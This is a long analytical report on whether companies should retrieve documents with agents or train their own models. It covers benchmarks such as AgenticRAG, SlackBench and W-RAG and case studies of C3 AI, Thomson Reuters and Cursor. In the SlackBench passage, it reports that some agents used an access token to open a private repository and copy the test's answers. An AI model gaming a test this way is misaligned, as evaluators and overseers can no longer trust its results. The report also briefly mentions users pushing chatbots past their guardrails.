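Suresh and colleagues tested the system on three datasets. BRIGHT has 861 questions, mostly from Stack Exchange forums, and 5,650 web pages averaging 16,000 tokens. They scored the system on BRIGHT by recall@1, the share of a question's correct pages that the system ranks first. WixQA has customer questions about the website builder Wix and 6,221 help articles. FinanceBench has 150 questions about 84 company filings, which average 143 pages.

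| Test | Best single-search system in the comparison | AgenticRAG with GPT-5-mini | AgenticRAG with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT, recall@1 | 27.8% | 43.5% | 49.6% |
| WixQA, factual accuracy on expert-written answers | 0.85 | 0.96 | Not stated |
| FinanceBench, correct answers | 24.2% | 92.0% | 91.8% |

The large FinanceBench gap reflects both better tools and a newer model. The 24.2 percent comes from *Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study that used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and only part of the dataset. In the same study, an agent using that model could search repeatedly with keyword tools. It averaged 32.7 percent over three runs, a gain of about 8 points. On five other document sets, it reached only 91 percent of ordinary RAG's score for correctness. Repeated searching evidently helped the older model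 much less than the newer one.

A more useful comparison is with GPT-5-mini when it was given the correct page. It answered 94.0 percent of the FinanceBench questions correctly, only 2 points (three questions) more than when it had to find the page itself. Some of those answers may have come from memory, because the filings are public. Tang and colleagues recommend also testing models without any documents to check for this.

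### How much came from the tools

The BRIGHT results show more clearly how much the tools and the model each contribute. A single search with Microsoft's search engine scored 8.4 percent. Giving GPT-5-mini the full set of tools with the same engine raised the score to 43.5 percent, a gain of 35 points. Replacing GPT-5-mini with Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 6 more points. Most of the gain came from letting a model search repeatedly and read what it found.

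Suresh and colleagues report an overall 5.9-fold improvement over a search engine designed for speed and scale. That engine ranks these pages much less accurately than the best embedding model. The improvement over that embedding model is 1.8-fold.

No single optional feature explains the gain. Removing the summarize tool or the option to find passages by meaning, or limiting the model to one query per search, changed the score by less than 3 points, well within the margin of error. The one-query limit did increase tool calls from 4.8 to 6.8 per question. GPT-5-mini mostly searched and opened documents, and used the find tool only about once in seven questions.

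Searching again only helps if the model searches differently. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler agent that could only search or answer. It searched again in just 10 percent of cases, and when it did, on average 53 percent of the documents it got back were the same as before. A fixed pipeline with a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, scored 49.5 out of 100 for ranking quality, while the agent scored 43.9.

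AgenticRAG's worst results were on the BRIGHT questions about Pony, a little-known programming language, which are the part of the test closest to the factory's problem with its control language. The system scored 7.1 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.8 percent with GPT-5-mini, compared with 5.4 percent for a plain keyword search. These scores exaggerate the failure because they count only the top-ranked page, while each Pony question has about seven correct pages. If every question had exactly seven, a perfect system would score about 14 percent. But even when the top three pages counted, GPT-5-mini found only 6.2 percent of the correct pages. Suresh and colleagues explain that the system is designed to examine a few promising documents in depth, while these questions require collecting many. A company with a private language may do better to give the agent the whole reference in one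 file, or to train the model on the language.

### What the extra searching costs

AgenticRAG used an average of 52,300 tokens per question on BRIGHT, 2.6 times as many as a single search. On FinanceBench it used 114,800, 7.8 times as many as a single search. At a price of $2 per million tokens, a FinanceBench answer would cost about 23 cents instead of 3 cents. A company whose employees asked 10,000 such questions a day would pay about $2,300 a day instead of $300.

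Suresh and colleagues give no waiting times, but Ferrazzi and colleagues found that their agent took 1.5 times as long as the fixed pipeline. Tang and colleagues cite a much larger difference in an earlier system, Adaptive-RAG, which took 0.35 seconds to answer without searching, 3.08 seconds with one search and 27.18 seconds with several searches. Searching several times also made its answers to simple questions slightly worse.

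In its trials, Microsoft responded by sending simple questions to ordinary RAG and only complex ones to the agent. An operator at a stopped press could then get the meaning of F-317 from one quick search, while an engineer investigating a month of faults could wait for the agent.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

AgenticRAG searches documents in a single index, but a company's information is usually spread over many programs. A connector links an AI product to one of these programs, such as Slack or a maintenance database. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for these links. An MCP server sends the AI application a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it needs. When the model chooses a tool, the application sends the request to the server and adds the reply to the model's input. The factory can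 therefore write one server for its maintenance database and use it with any AI product that supports MCP.

Giving an agent access to a workplace's data does not guarantee good answers. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 combinations of models and agent software on a simulated research workplace with about 3,000 Slack messages, 14 code repositories and nine Google Docs. The best agent, which used Gemini 4 Argon, scored 80.3 percent, but most scored below 66 percent. Three researchers who could use AI tools averaged 84.5 percent, with a margin of error that includes the best agent's score.

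Many of the failures came from poor checking. An agent asked when two colleagues last met might find a meeting in one channel, check only the nearby messages and miss a later meeting recorded elsewhere. An agent would make the same mistake if it opened the factory's old manual and never looked for a newer one. Agents also treated plans as finished work and answered questions that rested on a false assumption. Training a model on old Slack messages would not obviously fix these errors. Newer general models made fewer of them. With the same agent software, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56.5 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 72.7 percent.

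When Li and colleagues let seven of the agents read exported Slack files directly instead of through MCP tools, scores rose by an average of 7.85 points. The MCP search tool returned a lot of extra data with each message, which filled up the model's input. Opus 5.5 gained only 1 point from direct access, but its costs fell by 54 percent. However, an export goes out of date and may not preserve each employee's access rights.

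### When standard RAG writes incomplete documents

Companies also want AI to write long documents that draw on several departments' knowledge. *W-RAG* (Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 briefs for company policies, product launches, merger reports and academic programmes. The system could draw on four collections of about 500 public documents each: corporate, scientific, regulatory, and market and news. Each type of document had a checklist of about twelve things a valid draft must contain. A language model scored the drafts against the checklist, and people checked its scores.

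Drafts written with standard RAG were fluent but met only 32.5 percent of the requirements on average. Standard RAG ranks passages from all the collections in one list, so a collection that is larger or closer in wording to the brief can crowd out the others. A draft policy for a telehealth service might then discuss the market at length but omit the regulations.

W-RAG ranks the passages within each collection separately and gives every collection its own share of the prompt. It first extracts the brief's topics, using a map of the subject that experts have checked. It then scores each collection j:

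Sⱼ = 0.7 × topic match + 0.1 × size + 0.2 × category match

Each collection's share of the prompt's space for sources is its score, Sⱼ, divided by the sum of all the scores. If the regulatory, scientific, corporate and market collections scored 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, a prompt with room for 10,000 tokens of sources would contain 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 tokens from them, respectively.

| System | Requirements met | Retrieved passages that were relevant |
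|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| RAG with the subject map, one ranking for all collections | 43.0% | 54.5% |
| W-RAG | 68.0% | 75.8% |

GPT-4.1 wrote the drafts in all three cases, so the improvement came from better retrieval, not training. The mix of sources mattered as well as their relevance. For product launches in AI and digital media, the subject map raised the share of relevant passages from 45 to 74 percent, but the share of requirements the drafts met rose by only 4 points. W-RAG raised relevance only slightly further, to 78 percent, but the share of requirements met rose from 38 to 58 percent.

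The briefs were synthetic, and even W-RAG left about a third of the requirements unmet. Dhulipala and colleagues also did not compare W-RAG with an agent. An agent could search each collection separately for every item in the brief, and might do as well without the 16 subject maps that W-RAG needed.

Some of what is missing from such drafts may not be in any document. Dhulipala and colleagues also describe a team of about 15 people who used a retrieval system related to W-RAG to draft bids for US government contracts. Users reported saving 12 to 18 hours per team each week. They still had to do a lot of work on the executive summaries, the staffing plans and the case for choosing their company, which depended on strategy and unwritten knowledge. Training a model on the same documents would not have supplied that knowledge either.

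### Knowledge in the weights or in the files

Knowledge in a model's weights is available at every step of an agent's work without another search, which is one argument for Forge. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because an agent that has opened a document keeps the text in its input and can use it in later steps. AgenticRAG also reuses documents for follow-up questions. However, the model has to process that text again at each step, which costs money, and a long input can make it less accurate.

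The argument is stronger for rules that an agent has no cue to look up. An agent writing a control script won't search for a rule about cooling the press if nothing suggests that the rule exists. Agents can also skip searches they should make. Ferrazzi and colleagues' agent searched for nearly all the finance and grammar questions that required it, but for only 49 percent of the factual claims it was supposed to check against Wikipedia. Their paper describes the error as searching too often, but a system that always searched scored 100 percent on this measure, so the low score must reflect skipped searches. The factory could put a short list of essential rules into every prompt. Training becomes more attractive when the list is too long for that and rarely changes.

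Files are better for facts that do change, because the company can update them without retraining. In AgenticRAG, the model is also instructed to cite a source whenever it uses retrieved information, so an operator can read the page before shutting down the press.

Tang and colleagues point out that a citation does not prove the answer came from the cited page, because the model may have learned the answer in training. This matters more after custom training, since a model trained on the old manual could cite the new page and still tell the operator to change the filter. The factory could test for this by altering a page in a test copy of the manual and checking whether the answer changes.

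Retrieval can also preserve access restrictions, since AgenticRAG uses the company's existing search system and its document permissions. This protection depends on what the agent's account can open. During the development of SlackBench, Li and colleagues gave agents a GitHub access token that also opened the private repository with the test's answers, and a few agents copied them. Permissions also don't control how the output is shared. A manager can ask an agent to summarise confidential pay records and then send the summary to the whole department.

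A company that trains a model can keep these advantages by training it to search. Tang and colleagues describe Search-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to alternate between reasoning and searching.

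## C3 AI, Thomson Reuters and Cursor: companies that retrain open-weight models

Most of the comparisons between training and retrieval so far came from research groups. Three companies have made similar comparisons on their own work and then put the trained models into products. C3 AI sells software for building business applications, Thomson Reuters sells legal, tax and news information, and Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Each first used easier methods, such as renting frontier models or attaching a LoRA adapter, and later retrained open-weight models.

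### C3 AI: a private programming language

Developers on C3 AI's platform use the C3 AI Type System, a language the company invented for describing data, analytics and business rules. The language and the code libraries around it are private, so general models have had almost no chance to learn them. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that C3 AI was already fine-tuning models to write the language.

C3 AI checked whether frontier models could do the work before it committed to training Narwhal, its current model. *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models* (Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 97 real programming tasks. In each task, the model receives an empty function with a short description and has to write the code. Unit tests, small programs that run the code and check its results, determine whether it passes.

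| Method | Tasks passed | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model with one search of the documentation | 11% | 1–2 seconds |
| Frontier model as an agent with tools and skills | 60–61% | About 2 minutes |
| Narwhal V11, trained by C3 AI | 74% | Under 1 second |

Narwhal has 27 billion weights and runs on a single graphics processor. Delgoshaie and colleagues don't say what it cost to train.

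The search found relevant pages, but they did not measurably improve the results. Code in a private language depends on many small conventions, such as which types exist, what a method is called and which parameters it takes. Searching with the task's description finds pages about the task, and the model probably fills in everything else with conventions from public languages. An agent can look up each convention when it needs it, which would explain much of the jump to 60 percent. Microsoft's AgenticRAG had similar trouble with questions about the little-known language Pony.

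C3 AI trains Narwhal by continuing to pretrain a strong open-weight model on the company's own code. It has done this for five generations, and each stronger base model produced a better specialist with the same training method. But continued pretraining alone levelled off at about 75 percent on C3 AI's measure of domain performance, even when the base model scored about 99 percent on a general benchmark.

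To improve Narwhal further, the company collected users' questions that the model had answered badly. It wrote a rubric for good answers, covering structure, syntax and the correct use of the code libraries. Another language model scored Narwhal's attempts against the rubric, and the company used those scores to adjust Narwhal's weights through reinforcement learning. Scores on questions kept out of the training rose from 65 to 83 percent. Scores on the programming test also rose by 6 to 8 points, although the training had included no tasks of that kind. Delgoshaie and colleagues found the rubric harder to get right than the algorithm, because vague criteria produced inconsistent scores.

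C3 AI ran all these tests itself, and it sells the platform that Narwhal supports. Narwhal's lead over the agents is 13 or 14 tasks, which is close to the smallest difference that a test of this size can distinguish from chance. Delgoshaie and colleagues don't say whether they removed the test functions from the code that Narwhal trained on. They praise Claude Opus 4.7 in their opening paragraph but tested its predecessor, so the best agent available at the time might have come closer to Narwhal's score.

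None of this can explain such a large difference in speed. Suggestions in a code editor have to appear while the developer is typing, so an agent that takes two minutes can't provide them. Two minutes hardly matters when a developer hands over a whole feature and returns to it later. C3 AI uses both kinds of model. Its coding product works with any vendor's models and benefits from improvements in frontier models, according to C3 AI's *C3 Code FAQs* (2026), while Narwhal also answers support questions and searches the documentation.

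Delgoshaie and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could likewise train a model on equipment manuals and repair histories, so that new technicians could diagnose faults on their first day. Their programming test is weak evidence for this. The press factory's control language resembles the Type System, but the meaning of fault code F-317 is a single fact that a model can look up without being trained on it.

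### LoRA's side effects at Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions and legal commentary, and sells CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers. In 2024 it bought Safe Sign, a British start-up that had developed a small legal language model, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Is Coming, TR’s Own Legally-Trained LLM* (2026). In August 2026 the company launched its own model, Thomson.

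Thomson Reuters began with commercial models and simple LoRA fine-tuning, according to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026), which draws on an interview with Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer. The tuned models got better at the tasks they were trained on but worse at others. Lorica gives no scores, so the size of the decline is unclear.

LoRA can still cause such damage even though it leaves the original weights frozen, because an attached adapter affects every answer, including answers to questions unrelated to the new task. Detaching the adapter restores the original model but removes the new skill. A company could also send unrelated questions to the original model, but that helps only if the target task doesn't depend on the damaged abilities.

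Companies that do legal work usually need their own custom-trained models. But Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, cites research showing that specialised training mainly erodes a model's ability to follow instructions. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract may also specify the jurisdiction, the firm's format and the clauses to leave out. If the model understands the contract but ignores those requests, the lawyer has to redo the work.

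Thomson Reuters tested LoRA again when it began continued pretraining. *Thomson*, the technical report on the model by Chen, Parker and colleagues, compares LoRA with other ways of limiting forgetting, such as training more slowly or for a shorter time. All of them protected the model's general abilities but weakened its learning of the law to a similar extent. After the later stages of training, none of the resulting models was better at law or general tasks than one that had skipped continued pretraining.

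These results come from an attempt to teach a model a whole profession. A factory that wants one narrow skill may not care if the adapter makes the model worse at writing essays. It would still need to check that the model follows instructions about the job.

### How Thomson Reuters trained its model

The company started with Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that had already been through instruction training. It then took five steps:

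1. With Imperial College London, the team made the model's answers on contested political topics more even-handed. The result was an intermediate model called Snowdon.
2. It continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, chosen from a pool of more than 19 trillion.
3. It merged the resulting weights with the weights from before step 2.
4. It applied DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, first to a broad range of tasks and then to long research tasks.
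5. It applied reinforcement learning, first to short questions and then to whole research reports that the model wrote using search tools.

Thomson Reuters split its text for continued pretraining roughly equally among its own documents, synthetic rewrites of them, and general text for replay. One rewrite turned a court opinion full of citations into a case study with key questions, an analysis and answers. EntiGraph and Wnuan also converted documents into other forms before training on them. Thomson Reuters has so far used less than a tenth of its content.

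Step 3 is the main defence against forgetting. In its simplest form, merging takes a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

W_merged = (1 − λ)W_before + λW_after

With λ at 0.3, each weight moves 30 percent of the way from its old value to its new one. The team compared gentle and aggressive training at a range of merge ratios. Aggressive training followed by a merge that kept less of the change gave better results than gentle training, both in law and in general tasks. These merged models also outperformed a model that had skipped continued pretraining.

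The team skipped a separate round of fine-tuning on example answers, because it quickly damages general abilities even when the examples are varied. The precautions seem to have worked, since Thomson scored 89.9 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 91.4 percent for Qwen. Wnuan lost almost 9 points on the same test.

For DPO, a language model read the company's documents and wrote questions that each document could answer. A judge with access to the document then compared candidate answers, so it could reject any that sounded convincing but contradicted the source. For research tasks, the team built an agent system in which a planner divides a question into topics, separate workers search for evidence, and a final step writes a report with citations.

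The last training run for the large model cost less than $450,000 in computing. The whole effort, including staff, legal experts and earlier experiments, cost about $40 million.

### What the training improved

Chen and colleagues tested every model under the same conditions and with the same tools in tests that involved them. The table compares Thomson with its base model, a leading proprietary model and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. All scores are percentages.

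| Test | Qwen3.5, before training | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten legal tests | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 78.1 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark (one of the ten) | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 84.6 |
| Legal research reports (one of the ten) | 87.3 | 88.9 | 90.8 | 89.0 |
| Average of two tax tests | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 | 84.6 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 | 56.0 |
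| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 | 91.0 |
| Average of all 24 tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 77.2 |

Thomson beat its base model on all ten legal tests, so the training improved its legal work. A smaller version with 35 billion weights also improved, with its average legal score rising from 72.7 to 75.2 percent. That put it ahead of the Qwen model eleven times its size that had not been retrained. Coding got worse, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect other work, since agents often need to operate a computer.

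The overall gain of 5.5 points is weaker evidence about the effect of legal training, because more than half of it comes from two tests, political neutrality and the handling of long inputs. Snowdon had already made most of those gains before any training on the company's archive.

GLM-5.2 almost matched Thomson on the legal average, although Thomson Reuters had not trained it. Chen and colleagues estimate that the gains from their method equaled up to seven months of general progress. A company that waited half a year for a better open-weight model might therefore have gained about as much. Thomson Reuters can also apply its method to the newer model, and Kardos-Nyheim writes that the team has changed the base model many times.

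The research reports are the most direct comparison with retrieval, because the untrained model could use the same search tools. On the 53 legal questions, training raised the score by only 1.6 points. Thomson's reports were more complete, covering 87 percent of the required points compared with 82 percent for Qwen, but their sources supported slightly fewer of their claims, with a factuality score of 0.83 compared with 0.85. On the 48 tax questions, completeness rose more, from 63 to 75 percent, again with a slight loss in factuality.

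Thomson's advantage in factuality came from the databases it searched, which a rented model can search too. Kardos-Nyheim presents factuality as Thomson's great strength, with a score of 0.83 against 0.65 and 0.68 for two frontier models. Those models searched the open web, while Thomson searched Westlaw and Practical Law, Thomson Reuters's library of legal guidance. When Chen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same tools, it scored 0.86.

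A blind study of complete systems also cannot isolate the effect of training. Thirty-five attorney editors wrote 3,035 tasks and compared two unlabelled answers to each. On legal tasks, they preferred Thomson's answer 54 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the rival, and the rival's answer 26 to 33 percent of the time. Thomson's system had legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals had web search. Chen and colleagues describe the study as a comparison of what institutions can offer, and it is fair evidence about the product as a whole.

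Thomson handles only about 5 to 10 percent of CoCounsel's model use, Hron told Lorica. It mainly reviews large numbers of documents, such as all the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. CoCounsel still uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for other work. According to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026), Hron said that Thomson needs to lead only in law and doesn't have to keep up with general models in every respect.

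### Cursor: training inside the product

Cursor began as a code editor that sold access to other companies' models. Its users can ask an agent to fix a bug or add a feature, and the agent searches the code, edits files and runs commands. Cursor calls its own models for this work Composer. The company did its first continued pretraining for Composer 2, released in March 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *Cursor launches Composer 2 AI coding model, based on Kimi K2.5*.

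Cursor's research team describes the method in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team tested candidate base models on their knowledge of programming and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, then chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so it takes less computation to run than a model of the same size that uses all its weights.

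Unlike C3 AI, Cursor had no private language to teach its model. Kimi's training data already included a great deal of code, but further pretraining on code still helped. To find out why, the team gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after pretraining scored higher after reinforcement learning.

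The reinforcement learning took place in copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools that users' agents have. For each task, the model made several attempts, and training favoured the ones that produced correct, concise code. The team also subtracted a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, and the next 5 add another 2. The penalty for extra effort is therefore high on an easy task, where users notice every delay, and low on a long one.

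Training in the product also let the team correct bad habits. The model sometimes wrote long passages of reasoning into code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal, and the team added further rewards to correct this. As training went on, the model solved more tasks on average, and also solved more of them at least once in several attempts. It had apparently learned to solve new problems and become more consistent on those it could already solve.

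Cursor built its main test, CursorBench, from its engineers' real sessions with coding agents. The typical request is short and vague, with a median of 390 characters. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two public tests. The table gives the percentages that Cursor published. Cursor ran the tests in its own software, except that Claude's 58.0 on Terminal-Bench comes from the official leaderboard, where the model ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model's developer reported the scores in parentheses.

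| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, before training | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Cursor's training raised Kimi's score on CursorBench by 25 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests models on fixing real bugs in several programming languages, the gain was 9 points when Kimi was run in Cursor's software, but less than 1 point over the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. Much of what Composer learned may therefore be how to work with Cursor's tools and the kind of requests Cursor gets. That is useful to Cursor's customers, but it doesn't make Composer much better at programming in general.

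An outside test of the next version, Composer 2.5, supports this reading. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports the scores on a coding index run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's software, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, both at high effort in their own developers' software. Composer beat both models when they ran in Cursor's software.

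The models differ more in cost than in accuracy. The fast version of Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.44 per task, while Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost $4.14, about nine times as much, and scored 4 points higher on the index. Some of the saving comes from Kimi's efficient design, which a company can use without training anything.

Cursor adapted the model extensively, however. It says that 85 percent of the computing budget for Composer 2.5 went to additional training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. To run the practice sessions for this training, Cursor's researchers built a system that manages hundreds of thousands of virtual computers in each cluster.

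Cursor may also stop depending on open-weight models. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the product Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The Batch reports that Cursor is training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, an option few companies that adapt a model will have. The product still offers models from Anthropic and Google.

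### What the three companies share

Each company has training material that competitors would struggle to copy. C3 AI has years of code in a language that hardly anyone else writes. Thomson Reuters has its archive and more than 3,000 legal and tax experts. Most of the code Cursor needs is public, but its product gives it realistic environments for training a model.

They also have tests they trust, which let them notice when training makes a model worse. Testing was easiest for C3 AI and Cursor, because a computer can run code and check the result. Legal answers need human judgement, and experts disagree. Kardos-Nyheim cites a study in which three lawyers graded the same exam answers, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Thomson Reuters had experienced lawyers work full-time for months on detailed rubrics, and its experts prepared more than 11,000 test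 items.

All three companies use their models heavily enough that a small improvement in speed or price matters. C3 AI uses Narwhal in four parts of its business, Thomson processes contracts in bulk, and Cursor's Composer may take hundreds of steps on a single request. Customers pay partly for the quality of the models' answers, so better training can increase revenue as well as save money.

All three companies use their own models where those are faster, cheaper or better suited to the task, and offer rented frontier models for other tasks.

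### What a bank or manufacturer can learn from them

C3 AI, Thomson Reuters and Cursor sell software or information, so they can spread the cost of a model over many customers. A bank that trains a model for its own staff has to recover the cost from that staff's work alone. It may also lack the people to do the training. Thomson Reuters needed about 30 scientists and engineers, some of whom joined when it acquired Safe Sign.

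These three companies are also a selective sample, because a company whose trained model performed worse than a rented one has little reason to publish a technical report about it. C3 AI and Cursor sell products built around their models, and Thomson Reuters has begun talks about licensing Thomson to law firms, so their own tests deserve less weight than the outside figures for Composer.

C3 AI's case and Ericsson's attempt to translate code from an internal language are the closest matches for the press factory. The factory could follow C3 AI's order of work before retraining a model of its own. It could collect a hundred typical jobs for its presses, describe the correct part for each, and use a simulator to check the scripts. It could then give a current frontier agent the full command list, some good examples and access to the simulator.

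If the agent passes most of the jobs in two minutes each, the factory has little reason to train a model, because an engineer preparing tomorrow's production can wait that long. If the agent keeps failing, the factory can try training an open-weight model on its existing scripts. Continued pretraining on only a few hundred scripts may not achieve much, but the factory could use the simulator to score the model's attempts for reinforcement learning, provided the model already gets some scripts right.

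A bank that mainly wants answers about its lending policies needs to retrieve the right information, and judging by Thomson Reuters' research scores, good databases would help it more than training. But if the bank still runs its accounts on millions of lines of code in its own programming language, its situation is much closer to C3 AI's.

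## Are general chatbots on the way out? OpenAI's retreat from fine-tuning and Mistral's own products

In 2026, Cursor, Thomson Reuters and C3 AI were all running models they had trained themselves, but in May OpenAI began to close the service through which thousands of other organisations had fine-tuned its models. The evidence is therefore mixed for the claim, sometimes made about Forge, that it marks the end of universal chatbots, meaning one general model that everybody uses for everything.

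No major news outlet or analyst firm seems to have used that phrase. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* came close, describing Mistral as "no longer content to compete on model benchmarks alone". Patience, the Futurum analyst, disagreed, saying that most enterprises don't need a frontier model of their own.

People who predict the end of chatbots may mean that agents will replace conversation, that specialised models will replace general ones, or that companies will own models instead of renting them. Any of these could happen without the others. A move from conversation to agents, for instance, doesn't give a company a reason to train a model.

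### From conversation to agents

Most talk of chatbots being on the way out concerns agents. In June 2026, Miller (2026) paraphrased Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, in *Mistral AI Advances Agentic AI with Vibe Platform*, writing that he "suggests that the era of simple chatbots is coming to an end". In a CNBC interview that month, *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), Mensch said that customers were moving to systems that run in the background, and that agents produce many more tokens.

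The idea is older than Forge. In November 2025, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, said the chatbot was giving way to the "digital coworker" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A senior OpenAI employee later told the Financial Times that "chat is dead" (The Decoder, *OpenAI says "chat is dead" and plans to rebuild ChatGPT*). OpenAI planned to turn ChatGPT into a "superapp" with coding tools and agents. Its executives expected the new products to bring in more revenue before a planned stock market listing (Ars Technica, *"Chat is dead"*, 2026).

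None of this makes the model less general. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's chief product officer, described a personal agent that would help people with everything in their lives, which is a broader product than a chatbot. At the press factory, the same general model could power a chatbot that explains F-317 when an operator types in the code, or an agent that notices the code in the press's log, opens the current manual and drafts an order for a new pump.

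Liability has also led some companies to drop chatbots, because users can push a chatbot into harmful subjects despite its guardrails (Olson, 2025, *AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*). The factory could avoid this by replacing the text box with a button that explains the current fault, and it could still rent the model behind the button.

### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

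OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By the following April, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). The company predicted at the time that "the vast majority of organizations" would eventually develop customised models.

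OpenAI's 2025 guide for businesses, *AI in the Enterprise*, compared a GPT model to a "store-bought suit" and fine-tuning to "the tailored option", and said the most successful companies were often those that customised and trained their own models. Its example was Lowe's, an American home improvement chain that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on product data and improved the accuracy of its product tags by 20 percent and its error detection by 60 percent. OpenAI gave no starting figures and did not compare the tuned model with a newer general one.

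On 22 April 2026, a customer was told on OpenAI's developer forum that fine-tuning was "not being removed", according to a copy of the thread, *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026). Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced that it was winding fine-tuning down. The dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring.

| Date | Change |
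|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not run a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train one |
| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI shuts down tuned versions of several older models, including o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start new training |

The choice of models was already narrow. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that supervised fine-tuning worked only with versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning only with o4-mini. OpenAI's public documentation listed no GPT-5 model as open to tuning. If the customer was right about o4-mini, reinforcement learning in effect ended in October, about eleven weeks before the official last date.

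Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the general models they are based on. OpenAI has set no retirement date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini, and it normally gives at least six months' notice. A company that tunes GPT-4.1 mini in the first week of January 2027 could therefore lose the tuned model by that summer and be unable to train a replacement on the same service.

### Why OpenAI stopped

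OpenAI explained its decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it saw fewer uses that required fine-tuning.

This explanation is believable for much of what the 2025 guide advertised, such as product descriptions in a consistent voice for retailers and properly formatted citations for law firms. A model that follows instructions well can produce both from a style guide in its prompt. The explanation is weaker for skills that a model can't learn from public text, such as writing C3 AI's private language.

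Whether prompting is cheaper than fine-tuning depends on volume. OpenAI reported in 2024 that the job site Indeed had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its job recommendations and cut the length of its prompts by 80 percent. The company then went from fewer than a million messages a month to about 20 million. If each prompt shrank from 1,000 tokens to 200, Indeed would save 16 billion tokens a month, worth $8,000 at 50 cents per million tokens, minus any surcharge for running a tuned model. Few companies send 20 million similar messages a month, so for most of them the saving would hardly pay for an engineer's time.

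Demand for fine-tuning may have been low. Laurie Voss, who works at the AI monitoring company Arize, took the closure as a sign that most AI engineers don't want to fine-tune models. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, argued that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money, for vendors as well as users, and he thinks the same of retrieval based on embeddings. Sawers quotes both in an article for Tessl, which sells tools for managing what goes into an agent's input, so neither the article nor its publisher is neutral about alternatives to fine-tuning.

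OpenAI has not published how many customers were still tuning models in 2026. A low number would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI's limits on which models could be tuned would partly explain it. Customers had to choose between a tuned GPT-4.1 and an untuned GPT-5.5, and many would sensibly choose the newer model even if a tuned GPT-5.5 would have served them better.

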